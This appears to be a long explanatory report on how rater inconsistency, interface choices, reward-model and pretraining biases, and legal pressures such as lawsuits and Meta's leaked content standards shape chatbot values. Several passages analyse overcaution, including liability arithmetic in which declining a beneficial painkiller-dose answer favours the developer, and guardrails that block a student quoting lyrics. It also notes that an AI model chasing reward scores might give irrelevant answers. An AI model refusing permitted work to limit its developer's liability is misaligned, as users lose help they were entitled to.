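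On data like this, a seemingly neutral quality check that drops erratic raters would make the pooled verdict more cautious. If the developer then trained a model to refuse whatever the majority considered harmful, the model would refuse more requests, although nobody had asked for that. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

The researchers argue that even if the inconsistency is just noise, it won't average out over many ratings, because it leans towards permissive verdicts. They accept that someone who prefers one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. The inconsistency also persisted among people who had passed attention checks, which counts against the objection that raters weren't paying attention. Demographic, ideological and psychological measures explained almost none of the inconsistency,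 so a developer could not easily avoid the problem by hiring a different kind of person.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences are probably stable when one answer is clearly better than another. Raters who prefer a model that follows instructions to one that ignores them, for example, are unlikely to change their minds a week later. Preferences are less reliable on contested or unfamiliar judgements, such as whether a reply about suicide is supportive enough. These are also the judgements on which a rater's personal values could most affect a model, so the evidence of raters' influence is weakest where that influence would matter most. A rater with no firm view on such a question may adopt one from the developer's wording.

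### Changing the screen, the training and the question

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the people who collect ratings can change those ratings, using a simple driving game instead of a chatbot. Participants learned that a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and earns 50 points for reaching its destination. They then chose between short routes shown in pairs.

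Two sensible standards for judging a route in this game, the points earned so far and the quality of the decisions, can conflict. For example, a route that collects a coin but leads away from the destination has more points so far than one that collects nothing and heads straight there, even though the second route shows better decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a control group or to a group that they tried to influence towards one of these standards. The table gives the share of choices that matched the standard in each group, with the control group first.

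| What the researchers changed | People per group | Points so far | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed relevant figures beside each route | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Taught the standard | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Taught the standard, then tested it in a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changed only the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

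When the researchers put figures on the screen without telling anyone to use them, agreement rose by about 27 percentage points for points so far and about 20 for quality of decisions. A chatbot developer makes similar interface choices when deciding whether to show raters a safety label, a word count or a fact-checker's note beside each answer.

The teaching experiment most closely resembles work under rater guidelines. The researchers explained a standard, gave participants practice with feedback, and then asked a question that named the standard, such as which path had the highest score so far. The effect therefore reflects both the training and the wording of the question. Afterwards, participants rated how often they had agreed with the standard, on a scale from one to seven. The average was 6.3 for quality of decisions and 4.2 for points so far. People still followed the two standards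 at almost exactly the same rate, so at least in a game, people will apply a rule they have doubts about if they are trained to.

This influence had limits. People who had learned to judge the quality of decisions didn't apply that standard in a new game any more often than the control group did. They found it harder to concentrate than people who had learned to count points, and rated themselves worse at working out the relevant figure. The researchers blame fatigue, though the control group already matched the standard 73% of the time, which left less room for an effect. Raters given long, intricate guidelines by a developer might likewise tire and go back to their own habits.

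Changing one question had smaller and less predictable effects. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices about ten points towards that standard, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" made no clear difference. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers asked which path people would prefer to start with, hoping to draw attention to each path's expected results. The wording had no significant effect in that direction, but it significantly increased agreement with the standard based on good decisions. A developer can apparently influence ratings by accident, which fits Anthropic's experience with wording that made its early assistant evasive.

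By changing people's choices, the researchers' instructions usually also changed what the trained system learned. In most of the experiments, software that learned from the influenced choices played close to optimally more often than software that learned from the control group's choices. Teaching people to count the points scored so far was an exception.

The significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence. Except in the first experiment, each group had only nine or ten people, who made about 50 choices each. The accuracy tests count each choice as a separate observation, so one or two unusual participants could have greatly affected the results. All the participants also knew how the game awarded points. It must be easier to change how people apply a goal they have just learned than to change their opinion on whether a stranger should get a direct answer about painkillers.

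But a developer can influence ratings without changing that opinion, as long as the rater answers the developer's question instead of their own. The teaching experiment suggests that many people will, which is good evidence that developers can influence ratings through training and design. How well this works with professional raters and real chatbot answers remains unclear.

Raters may also try to influence the developer's model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and colleagues, who found that people often change their judgements when they believe their answers will train an AI system, sometimes to teach it norms they don't follow themselves. For example, a rater who would like a blunt answer about drug doses might choose the cautious one because they think a machine should be cautious. The rating would then reflect the rater's values, but not the answer they would want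 to receive.

### What the winning answers have in common

Researchers can also study ratings by identifying the values in a finished dataset. *Value Imprint* (2024) describes a technique for classifying these values and applies it to Anthropic's dataset, OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons and Alpaca GPT-4-LLM. The two most common categories across these datasets were "Wisdom/Knowledge" and "Information Seeking".

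That result is roughly what anyone would expect of data for training chatbots to answer questions. Developers choose most of what goes into the data, so the result shouldn't be read as a description of the raters. If both answers to a prompt convey information, the winner will too, whichever one the rater picks. An audit has to compare the winning answers with the losing ones to isolate the rater's contribution. *Value Imprint* also covers preferences from AI graders, so even a real pattern in the choices may not reflect a human preference.

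Findeis and colleagues introduced Inverse Constitutional AI in 2024. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, it looks for the rules that best explain which answers were preferred. Because it derives the rules from the choices, it avoids a limit of Buyl and colleagues' method, which can detect only the 21 principles the researchers supplied. But a rule can predict choices without being the reason for them. If cautious answers in a dataset are also longer, "prefer caution" and "prefer length" will explain many of the same choices, and an auditor will need pairs in which the more cautious answer is shorter to distinguish the two rules.

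Neither kind of audit can distinguish a rater's own preference from a developer's instruction. Suppose an audit finds that raters nearly always chose answers that referred people to a doctor over answers that didn't. The recorded choices would be the same whether the raters valued expert advice or were following a rule like Surge AI's ban on medical advice.

### The rater's background and state of mind

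*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews several studies of older labelling tasks that link ratings to the people who made them. Sap and colleagues found that people's beliefs and identities influenced whether they labelled language as toxic. Santy and colleagues found that language datasets and models match the judgements of Western, white, college-educated and younger people more closely than those of others. These findings are compatible with Ghafouri and colleagues' failure to predict inconsistency from demographics, because a person's background can affect their judgements without affecting how consistent those judgements are.

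Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters' psychological state during the work also influences their ratings. They suggest that raters under prolonged stress, for instance after reading many conversations about abuse or self-harm, may come to prefer replies that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation. They have no direct evidence of this among people who compare chatbot answers. They rely instead on reports of psychological strain among content moderators and safety labellers, who often work for the same kinds of vendor, and on a calculation of what would follow if the effect existed.

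The calculation is useful whatever one makes of the hypothesis. Suppose that a fraction *f* of ratings come from people in an altered state, and that this state raises their probability of choosing the more sympathetic reply by δ. The overall probability then rises from *p*<sub>0</sub> to

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If 20% of ratings are affected and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to that split gives the sympathetic reply a lead of about 0.12 points. In an idealised version of the last training step, this lead multiplies the odds of producing the sympathetic reply, compared with the other one, by

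$$e^{0.12/\lambda}$$

λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. With an illustrative weak penalty of 0.1, the odds of the sympathetic reply rise by a factor of about 3.3. A model that would otherwise produce the two replies equally often then produces the sympathetic one 77% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies whatever causes the tilt in ratings, whether it's the wording of a question or a misunderstood guideline. A developer that looked only at its ratings would see a nearly even split, while its users would get a noticeably more sympathetic chatbot. Real training is messier than this formula assumes, so the size of the amplification is uncertain.

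Hiring more raters wouldn't remove the tilt if they all worked under the same conditions, and it might not add much precision either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, each giving one rating, with a correlation of 0.1 between ratings in the same group. Their combined ratings are only about as precise as those of 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured the real correlation among chatbot raters.

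If the hypothesis is right, a rater's preference for unconditional validation should grow with the time they have spent on disturbing material, though only someone with a developer's or vendor's records could check this. Models trained by different workforces should also differ most in their replies to people in distress and least on neutral questions. Outsiders can test that, but a positive result would prove little, because companies also differ in how warm they want their models to be.

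### From public datasets to private ones

Applying any of these results to a current chatbot requires an assumption about data that outsiders can't see. Anthropic's public comparisons date from 2022 and came from raters with unusually loose instructions. Buyl and colleagues would probably measure less discretion in data from raters who had worked under 83 pages of rules, though long guidelines also create conflicts. They say they studied only two datasets, both about safety, because open preference data is scarce.

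Public datasets also lack the most useful information about raters and their work. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, they usually contain the prompts, the answers, the choice and often the time, but not always a reliable code for each rater. They usually omit what the rater had worked on before, how long the shift had lasted and how the vendor had assigned the tasks. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because most widely used datasets don't let researchers compare one person's ratings of the same or similar items. Researchers therefore can't tell consistent raters from erratic ones in most public preference data.

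A developer that pays experts and checks their work may get much more consistent judgements in its private data than a university survey does. But it may also make raters agree by dropping those who diverge, and that agreement would reflect the developer's influence rather than a shared human preference. The developer could test for this fairly cheaply by repeating some comparisons unannounced, and by giving the same comparisons to two randomly chosen groups under different guidelines. If the repeated answers were consistent and the two groups still disagreed, the guidelines would be the likely cause.

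## How reward models and chatbots compare with public opinion

Outsiders can't inspect the private ratings behind a current chatbot, but they can ask a model the questions pollsters ask the public and see whose answers are closest to its own. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) did this with 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans, a collection called OpinionQA. In the paper, a model's "opinions" are the human opinions it reflects.

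### From a survey question to a distance

One Pew question asks how much the ease of legally obtaining guns contributes to gun violence. The options are a great deal, a fair amount, not too much and not at all. Researchers show the model the question with lettered options and record the probability it gives each letter as the next piece of text. In an example that Santurkar and colleagues print, the logarithms of those probabilities for OpenAI's text-davinci-003 are −0.6, −0.8, −13.4 and −14.8. Converting them to probabilities and rescaling gives 55% for "a great deal", 45% for "a fair amount" and almost nothing for the rest. (The prompt may also have told the model to answer as a Democrat, so these figures only illustrate the arithmetic.)

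The researchers then number the options and compute the Wasserstein distance (WD), the least movement that turns one set of answers into another. Moving 10% of the answers by one option costs 0.1, and moving them by two options costs 0.2. The score for a set of questions *Q* is

$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{WD_q}{N-1}\right)$$

*N* is the number of options, excluding "refused", and a score of 1 means identical answers. In a hypothetical example, one group splits 40%, 20%, 25% and 15% across the four answers to the gun question, and another splits 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%.

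| Model's answers | Score against the divided group | Score against the more united group |
|---|---|---|
| 55% "a great deal", 45% "a fair amount" | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 100% "a great deal" | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 25% for each option | 0.88 | 0.70 |

"A great deal" is the most common answer in both groups, but a model that always gives it scores badly against both because it doesn't represent the people who chose other answers. A model that picks at random appears most similar to the divided group, even though its answers don't reflect any opinion. Both effects matter for the results that follow.

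### Base models and feedback-tuned models in 2023

Santurkar and colleagues compared the opinions expressed by nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 demographic groups. Some of the models were trained only to predict text (base models), and others were trained further on human feedback. All are now obsolete, so the results describe early practice.

| Group | OpenAI davinci (base) | OpenAI text-davinci-003 (tuned) | AI21 j1-grande (base) | AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) |
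|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |

The base models' answers were closest to those of people who were moderate, on lower incomes, and Protestant or Catholic. The answers of OpenAI's tuned models were closest to those of people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. Davinci was about equally close to liberals and conservatives, while text-davinci-003 was 0.038 closer to liberals. On a four-option question, that difference equals moving about 11% of the answers to an adjacent option.

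After feedback, the model's score fell against every group in the table, including by 0.053 for liberals and 0.090 for conservatives, so the model did not move closer to liberals. Much of the fall probably comes from overconfidence. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and its approval rating for Joe Biden exceeded 99%, which Santurkar and colleagues describe as close to a caricature of liberal opinion.

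Training can produce such certainty even when raters disagree. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use an idealised formula for the last training step. Under that formula, with the same weak penalty of 0.1, if raters split 60–40 between two answers, a model that starts out evenly balanced ends up giving the majority's answer 98% of the time.

AI21's tuned model changed less than OpenAI's. Santurkar and colleagues say it behaved like the base models, and its order of income groups did stay the same. But it also moved from slightly closer to conservatives to slightly closer to liberals, a shift a little over half as large as OpenAI's. The comparison between base and tuned models is rough because the vendors had not fully described them. Even the base model j1-grande may have had some training on instructions.

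On religion, though, the tuned OpenAI models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closer to conservatives than to liberals. All nine models poorly matched the opinions of people over 65, widowed people and frequent worshippers.

### Whose answers reward models score highly

A reward model learns directly from preference data, so it ought to show the effect of ratings more clearly than a finished chatbot does. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven openly available reward models on 493 OpinionQA questions. Reward models don't give probabilities, so Elle scored each question with each possible answer and converted the scores *r* into shares:

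$$P(\text{answer}) = \frac{e^{r(\text{answer})}}{\sum_{\text{all answers}} e^{r}}$$

Overall agreement with people varied mostly by reward model. Agreement with the participants in the PRISM dataset ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. Some of that spread may only reflect the scale on which each reward model scores answers. If a reward model scores the four gun answers 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the formula gives "a great deal" 46%. If another ranks them identically but its scores are four times as large, the figure is 86%.

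The order of the groups was more stable. For each reward model, Elle ranked the groups by how close they were to the model. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but 0.42 for education, 0.30 for ethnicity and 0.05 for citizenship.

These reward models most closely matched the opinions of Southerners with less formal education. People earning under $30,000 also ranked high for agreement, while some religious groups and people at the political extremes ranked low. This pattern is much more like that of the base models of 2023 than that of OpenAI's tuned models. If learning from preferences always pulled a model towards the views of affluent liberals, these reward models should have shown that shift.

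The result may partly be an effect of the method. A reward model that scores all the answers about the same gives a nearly even distribution, so it will appear to resemble whichever group is most divided. Also, a high score for "a great deal" means that the reply resembles ones raters preferred in comparisons, and the raters might have answered Pew's question differently themselves.

Elle also tried adding a description of a person to the prompt, such as their sex or age, to see whether the reward model would then favour that group's answers. The effects were small, and most reward models matched the target group better without the description. Developers therefore can't rely on naming a neglected group to make a reward model represent it.

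Developers choosing among open reward models often consult RewardBench, a benchmark that tests mainly whether a reward model can identify good chat replies, sound reasoning and safe behaviour. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) show in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* that a high RewardBench rank doesn't guarantee even-handed treatment of social groups. They tested 27 models, 24 of which had RewardBench scores. In one test, a reward model had to choose between a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of a short text.

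The reward model Skywork-8B chose the anti-stereotypical option 49% of the time overall, but the rate varied from 60% for religion and 57% for race to 42% for professions and 36% for gender. Across the 24 models, those with higher benchmark scores tended to avoid stereotypes about race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52) more often. For gender the correlation was −0.37, though that could be chance.

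Some reward models avoided stereotypes even when the alternative was irrelevant. InternLM2-7B, which avoided them most strongly of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely, preferred an irrelevant sentence to a coherent but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. A chatbot trained to maximize its scores might become less biased partly by giving irrelevant answers.

### Countries and dialects

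Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the comparison to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). They collected 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey into a set called GlobalOpinionQA. Their distance measure, unlike OpinionQA's, ignores the order of the answer options. They tested one of Anthropic's own models, which had learned from both human raters and a written constitution.

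The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but they could still differ widely from Americans' answers. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave a strong economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

When the questions were asked in Russian, the model's answers were still closest to public opinion in Western countries. Telling it to answer as a Russian moved its answers towards Russian opinion, but sometimes the changes reflected stereotypes. In that role, it gave a 74% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. About 31% of Russians hold that view, as do about the same share of Americans.

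Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, studied four chatbots at successive stages of training, from their base models (Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B) through the intermediate versions that developers had released. On 245 questions asked in seven countries, further training moved all four chatbots closer to American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but there was little change relative to opinion in Australia, Brazil and Germany.

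They also tested the models on different kinds of English. Each model was given transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and another guesses it, and had to produce the word. The base models did about equally badly with American, Indian and Nigerian speakers, getting roughly 5% to 8% right. After instruction fine-tuning, one Mistral model improved by 29 percentage points on American transcripts, 20 on Nigerian ones and 15 on Indian ones. Across the models, accuracy rose for all three groups but most for Americans, and the gap between dialects grew from about one point to as much as 17. Probably no developer intended this.

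### Objections to multiple-choice tests

People rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge that a slant in multiple-choice answers may not appear in conversation, and Durmus and colleagues warn that pollsters did not design these surveys for language models. Elle cites work by Röttger and colleagues, who found that chatbots often refuse to answer such questions, give invalid answers or change their answers when the format changes.

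The multiple-choice format can produce answers that a user might never see. On the question about sex outside marriage, the Anthropic model in its default setting gave 67% of its probability to "depends on the situation", which the test counts as an opinion. When the researchers let it write freely, it chose the same option but added that, as an AI system, it doesn't make moral judgements. This seems like trained neutrality, which a developer might want for reasons unrelated to any group's view of sex. Similarly, the models that Santurkar and colleagues tested refused as few as 1–2% of the questions, although developers encourage tuned models to avoid taking sides on contentious issues.

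The complaint about format has a reasonable reply. Santurkar and colleagues reworded the prompts and shuffled the options, and their results held. They also cite researchers who found a liberal slant by other methods, though they still regard the question as open. Elle argues that reward models avoid the problem of refusals because they score whatever answer they receive, but checked sensitivity to format on only one survey question. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that wording can greatly affect reward models too. When they added an explicit instruction to continue the text, InternLM2-7B switched from preferring anti-stereotypes to preferring stereotypes.

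The tests are therefore better at detecting large differences between models under identical conditions than at showing what any one model would tell a user. A difference of a few hundredths between two groups deserves little weight unless it appears across several formats.

### Tracing a resemblance to its source

If the format is sound and a chatbot does answer like a liberal graduate, it could have learned to do so from its initial training text, example answers, rater guidelines, an AI grader's labels or the raters' own views.

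Santurkar and colleagues noted that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resembled the InstructGPT raters, who were mostly young and university-educated. They cautioned that this doesn't identify the raters behind the models they tested, because OpenAI had not published that data. The resemblance is also loose. Many of the InstructGPT raters who described themselves were Filipino or Bangladeshi, while OpinionQA describes Americans, and graduates in different countries may not share the same politics. Nothing suggests that the raters earned $100,000 a year, as people in one of the closest groups did.

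The blog post *Large language model alignment "bias" and cultural consensus theory* (2023) attributes the slant to OpenAI, arguing that the company implicitly or explicitly chose the viewpoint of "a West-coast American liberal". The survey results are equally consistent with the slant coming from raters. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires studies that change one part of the training at a time.

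Comparing a model before and after a stage of training can show when a slant appears. In the dialect test, Ryan and colleagues found that most of the gap appeared during instruction fine-tuning, before any preference training, which changed it much less. The people who chose the example conversations therefore had more effect on that gap than those who compared answers.

Their results on national opinion also weaken the case that raters cause the shift. Three of the four chatbots learned from preferences supplied by GPT-4 rather than by people, yet they also moved towards American opinion. GPT-4 had learned partly from human feedback, so some raters' preferences may have reached these chatbots indirectly. But a developer can produce this shift without hiring raters for the preference stage.

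Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on which countries' opinions their model resembled. This doesn't contradict the shift among American groups in the OpenAI models, because national averages could easily miss a move from conservative Americans' views to liberal ones. The Anthropic model's raters were mainly North American, but this resemblance can't be credited to them because so many of the model's other influences were also American or English-speaking. Its constitution included principles encouraging it to consider perspectives from outside the United States, but these were evidently not enough to change which countries it resembled most.

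A bias in the reward model may also not carry over to the chatbot. Ryan and colleagues tested the reward model behind Starling, one of the four chatbots, on 554 questions about countries, taken from Reddit. The reward model rated more than 99% of other countries less favourably than the United States, but the chatbot trained with it did not seem to pick up this bias. An audit of a reward model is therefore weak evidence of what the chatbot will tell users.

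Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) most cleanly separate the effects of ratings from those of pretraining in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They trained reward models with the same preference data and settings, changing only the underlying language model, either Meta's Llama 3.2 3B or Google's Gemma 2 2B. Each reward model then scored every item in its vocabulary as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

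Reward models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and autonomy, such as "freedom" and "success". Those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". The same difference appeared in the underlying language models, including the versions with no instruction training, so the preference data can't have created it. When the reward models were trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through.

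More data reduced the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, but Christian and colleagues estimate that a substantial reduction took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Meta collected at least ten times as many for Llama 2, so a large developer's ratings may well outweigh this inherited difference. But reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. A striking gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because the training method deliberately preserves some of the original model's abilities.

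Pretraining also affects the finished chatbot directly, because the last step of RLHF starts from the original language model's probabilities and so carries over its leanings. Those leanings also enter through the reward model if the developer built it from the same language model. Raters influence this step only through the reward model.

The base model's family also explained much of what Ghazaryan and Dönmez found. Reward models with high benchmark scores avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often, but not when compared within the same family. Both findings suggest that a developer makes a choice about values when picking a base model, before anyone rates an answer.

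Christian and colleagues measured reactions to single words, and a preference for "freedom" over "love" doesn't establish a definite position on gun control or abortion. Their design would also work for political questions if researchers replaced the word lists with poll items. To isolate the raters' influence, a developer would have to reverse the design, keeping the base model and guidelines fixed while using, for example, conservative raters for one version and liberal raters for the other. If both versions still answered like liberal graduates, the raters' politics would be an unlikely explanation for those answers.

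## How lawsuits, regulation and legal review reach training

Ratings and poll comparisons can show which answers a model favours, but seldom why its developer wanted them. Legal records are better evidence of the developer's reasons, because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages, describe its training under oath or agree in writing on what its model will refuse. The records also show the role of people who don't rate answers but can hold the developer financially liable for them.

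### Why liability could make a model too cautious

Suppose that telling users the maximum dose of a painkiller occasionally ends in a lawsuit. Let *p* be the chance that one answer leads to a claim, *L* the cost of that claim to the developer, and *b* the developer's gain from answering. A developer that cares only about its own money declines when

$$pL > b$$

This formula leaves out the user's gain. In a hypothetical case, the chance of a claim is 1 in 10 million and the claim costs $5 million, so each answer costs the developer $0.50 on average. The developer gains $0.02 from answering and the user gains $3. The developer declines because it would lose an average of $0.48 per answer, even though answering would produce an average combined gain of $2.52.

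The example assumes that a refusal costs the developer nothing, either in court or in lost business. It also assumes that the developer knows the odds, treats a small chance of a large loss like a certain small one, cannot charge the user for the extra value, and can only answer or refuse. Finally, it assumes that the cost of the claim equals the harm done. Different assumptions can reverse the result:

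| Circumstances | Developer's average result from answering | Developer's choice | Combined result of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | −$0.48 | Declines | +$2.52 |
| A warning cuts the chance of harm and of a claim to 1 in 300 million | about +$0.003 | Answers | about +$3.00 |
| Only one injured person in 100 sues, and the answer is worth $0.10 to the user | +$0.015 | Answers | −$0.38 |

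Liability can therefore make a developer too careless or too cautious, depending on how many injured people sue. Competition also gives it a reason to answer. If one refusal in 500 drives away a subscriber who would have brought in $240 of profit, each refusal costs the developer 48 cents on average, which cancels what it saves by not answering.

A developer is unlikely to calculate the legal risk of every reply. More plausibly, a lawyer would assess a whole subject once, such as medication, and the conclusion would become a line in the rater guidelines or a principle for an AI grader. The same rule would then apply to questions about ordinary tablets and about chemotherapy. The best evidence of this is a legal concern written into the text that raters or graders work from. A filter or a public promise is weaker evidence, because a developer can add either without changing the ratings.

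### Meta's content standards

In August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. The document defines what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they build and train Meta's chatbots, according to *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the Reuters story as carried by Global News. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff approved the standards, as did its chief ethicist, so lawyers reviewed something very close to rater guidelines.

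Legal review does not always produce caution. These rules let chatbots "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also let chatbots write a paragraph arguing that black people are less intelligent than white people, and a false story about a living British royal having a sexually transmitted infection, as long as the chatbot labelled the story untrue.

The standards were more conventional on professional advice. They banned definitive legal, medical or financial advice in language such as "I recommend". A chatbot following that rule could apparently state the maximum dose of a painkiller as long as it didn't recommend taking it. The rule addressed a typical lawyer's concern, whether the chatbot seems to be acting as an adviser. It didn't cover whether the dose was right, and the standards left room for false medical information.

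This may be partly because the standards describe what Meta would tolerate. Under them, permitted replies aren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so a rater could allow a reply and still prefer another. The law was also unsettled. Evelyn Douek, who teaches at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that producing troubling material raises a different question from letting users post it, and that the legal questions haven't been answered yet. Lawyers who look for likely legal claims may approve a rule that would horrify most parents.

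Meta's leadership also seems to have wanted fewer restrictions. Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026) describes internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general filed in a lawsuit against Meta. An employee wrote in a summary of a February 2024 meeting that Mark Zuckerberg wanted to stress "choice and non-censorship" and be "less restrictive than proposed". Safety staff had objected to romantic chatbots that portrayed minors, and Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, warned of a backlash. The filing contains no messages written by Zuckerberg. Meta accuses the state of cherry-picking and points out that the same documents show he wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. Under either interpretation, the messages show executives and safety staff arguing over what the product should be, with little sign that lawyers decided the matter.

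Meta removed the passages on children after Reuters asked about them, and called them erroneous. The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025) reports that Meta then changed how it trains its chatbots. They would no longer discuss romance with teenagers. They would also stop discussing self-harm, suicide and eating disorders with them, and would direct teenagers who raised these topics to professional help. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* reports that Meta's contractors now train the chatbots under new guidelines, which Business Insider obtained.

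Outside pressure did reach the instructions for training, but it came from a news report and the politicians who reacted to it. In a letter that September, Markey (2025), a US senator, asked Meta how it had approved the standards and how it used them during development, and noted that Meta had revised them only once they became public. Within weeks, an embarrassing story had led to changes that the company's own legal review had not. A developer that fears such stories will behave much like one that fears lawsuits, so an outsider will struggle to tell the two motives apart.

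### Surge AI's list of websites

Surge AI's list of permitted and forbidden websites was even closer to the training data, because raters used it while working on Claude. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports that raters could draw on more than 120 sites, including those of Harvard, Bloomberg and the Mayo Clinic, when writing prompts and answers. They had to avoid more than 50 others, including The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, Reddit, Stanford University and the academic publisher Wiley.

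Several of the barred companies were in dispute with AI firms. Reddit had recently sued Anthropic, and The New York Times had been suing OpenAI since 2023. Tom's Guide considers copyright or licensing the most likely reason for the bans but admits that no outsider knows.

The permitted sites don't fit that explanation well, because many of them also restrict the use of their content, according to extracts from Business Insider's report that Price (2025) published on infoDOCKET, a library news site. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell and Morningstar told Business Insider that they had no agreement allowing Anthropic to train on their material. If copyright was the reason, whoever wrote the list seems to have been avoiding owners who might sue rather than all owners who hadn't given permission. That would fit the liability formula, in which an owner's rights matter only as far as they affect the chance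 and cost of a claim. The list could also reflect a hurried judgement of which sources were reliable, though that wouldn't easily explain why Cornell was permitted and Stanford wasn't.

If Anthropic is right that it didn't know about the list, its lawyers had no part in this caution. A rater writing an answer about painkillers could consult the Mayo Clinic but not a Times investigation or patients' accounts on Reddit. Claude might then be no more likely to refuse a question about painkillers, but its answer might read like a hospital website.

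### Song lyrics and Anthropic's guardrails

Copyright is the best-documented case of a legal rule entering training. In October 2023, music publishers including Concord and Universal Music companies sued Anthropic over its use of song lyrics, listing 500 songs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, described how the company trains Claude in a sworn statement to the court, *Declaration of Jared Kaplan in Support of Defendant's Opposition* (Kaplan, 2024). He stated that Claude's constitution contained a principle against copyright infringement, and that for the commercial release Anthropic fine-tuned Claude "specifically to prevent the regurgitation of copyrighted material".

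The publishers cited Anthropic's public helpfulness data from 2022, in which some raters asked for song lyrics, as evidence that the company had designed Claude to supply them. Kaplan replied that raters wrote their own prompts and used their own idea of helpfulness, that requests for lyrics were a tiny share of the total, and that the research predated Anthropic's decision to sell Claude. Anthropic had a reason to distance itself from those raters in court, but Kaplan's account fits the loose instructions the company published at the time. Some raters evidently thought it reasonable to ask an assistant for lyrics, so their influence, if any, favored supplying them. The released model instead learned from a written principle to withhold them.

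User safety can't explain such a refusal, because reading a chorus doesn't hurt anyone. A wish to treat songwriters fairly could, and the declaration doesn't rule this out. But Claude cited the law in its refusals. On 3 October 2023, about two weeks before the lawsuit, it told a user apparently connected with the publishers that it "cannot provide full song lyrics due to copyright restrictions", and gave a short summary instead. After the lawsuit, Anthropic added new guardrails (measures to block infringing output) and strengthened the existing ones. This fits the prediction that legal caution should increase after a claim, though Anthropic was already cautious before anyone sued. Most of the description of the guardrails is redacted in the public version of the declaration, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from training and how much from filters.

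A court order later made that caution hard to reverse. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), which the judge signed on 2 January 2025, records an agreement between the publishers and Anthropic. Anthropic must keep its existing guardrails and apply consistent ones to new models and products. It may change how the guardrails work if the changes do not materially weaken them. The publishers can notify Anthropic of lyrics that get past the guardrails, and Anthropic must investigate and state in writing how it will fix the problem or that it does not intend to. Anthropic admitted no liability.

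The order doesn't mention raters or fine-tuning, so Anthropic could comply by using filters alone. It is still strong evidence of legal influence over what users see, because it is enforceable and lets the publishers complain when the guardrails block too little. A student has no equivalent procedure when the same guardrails block a request to quote two lines in an essay.

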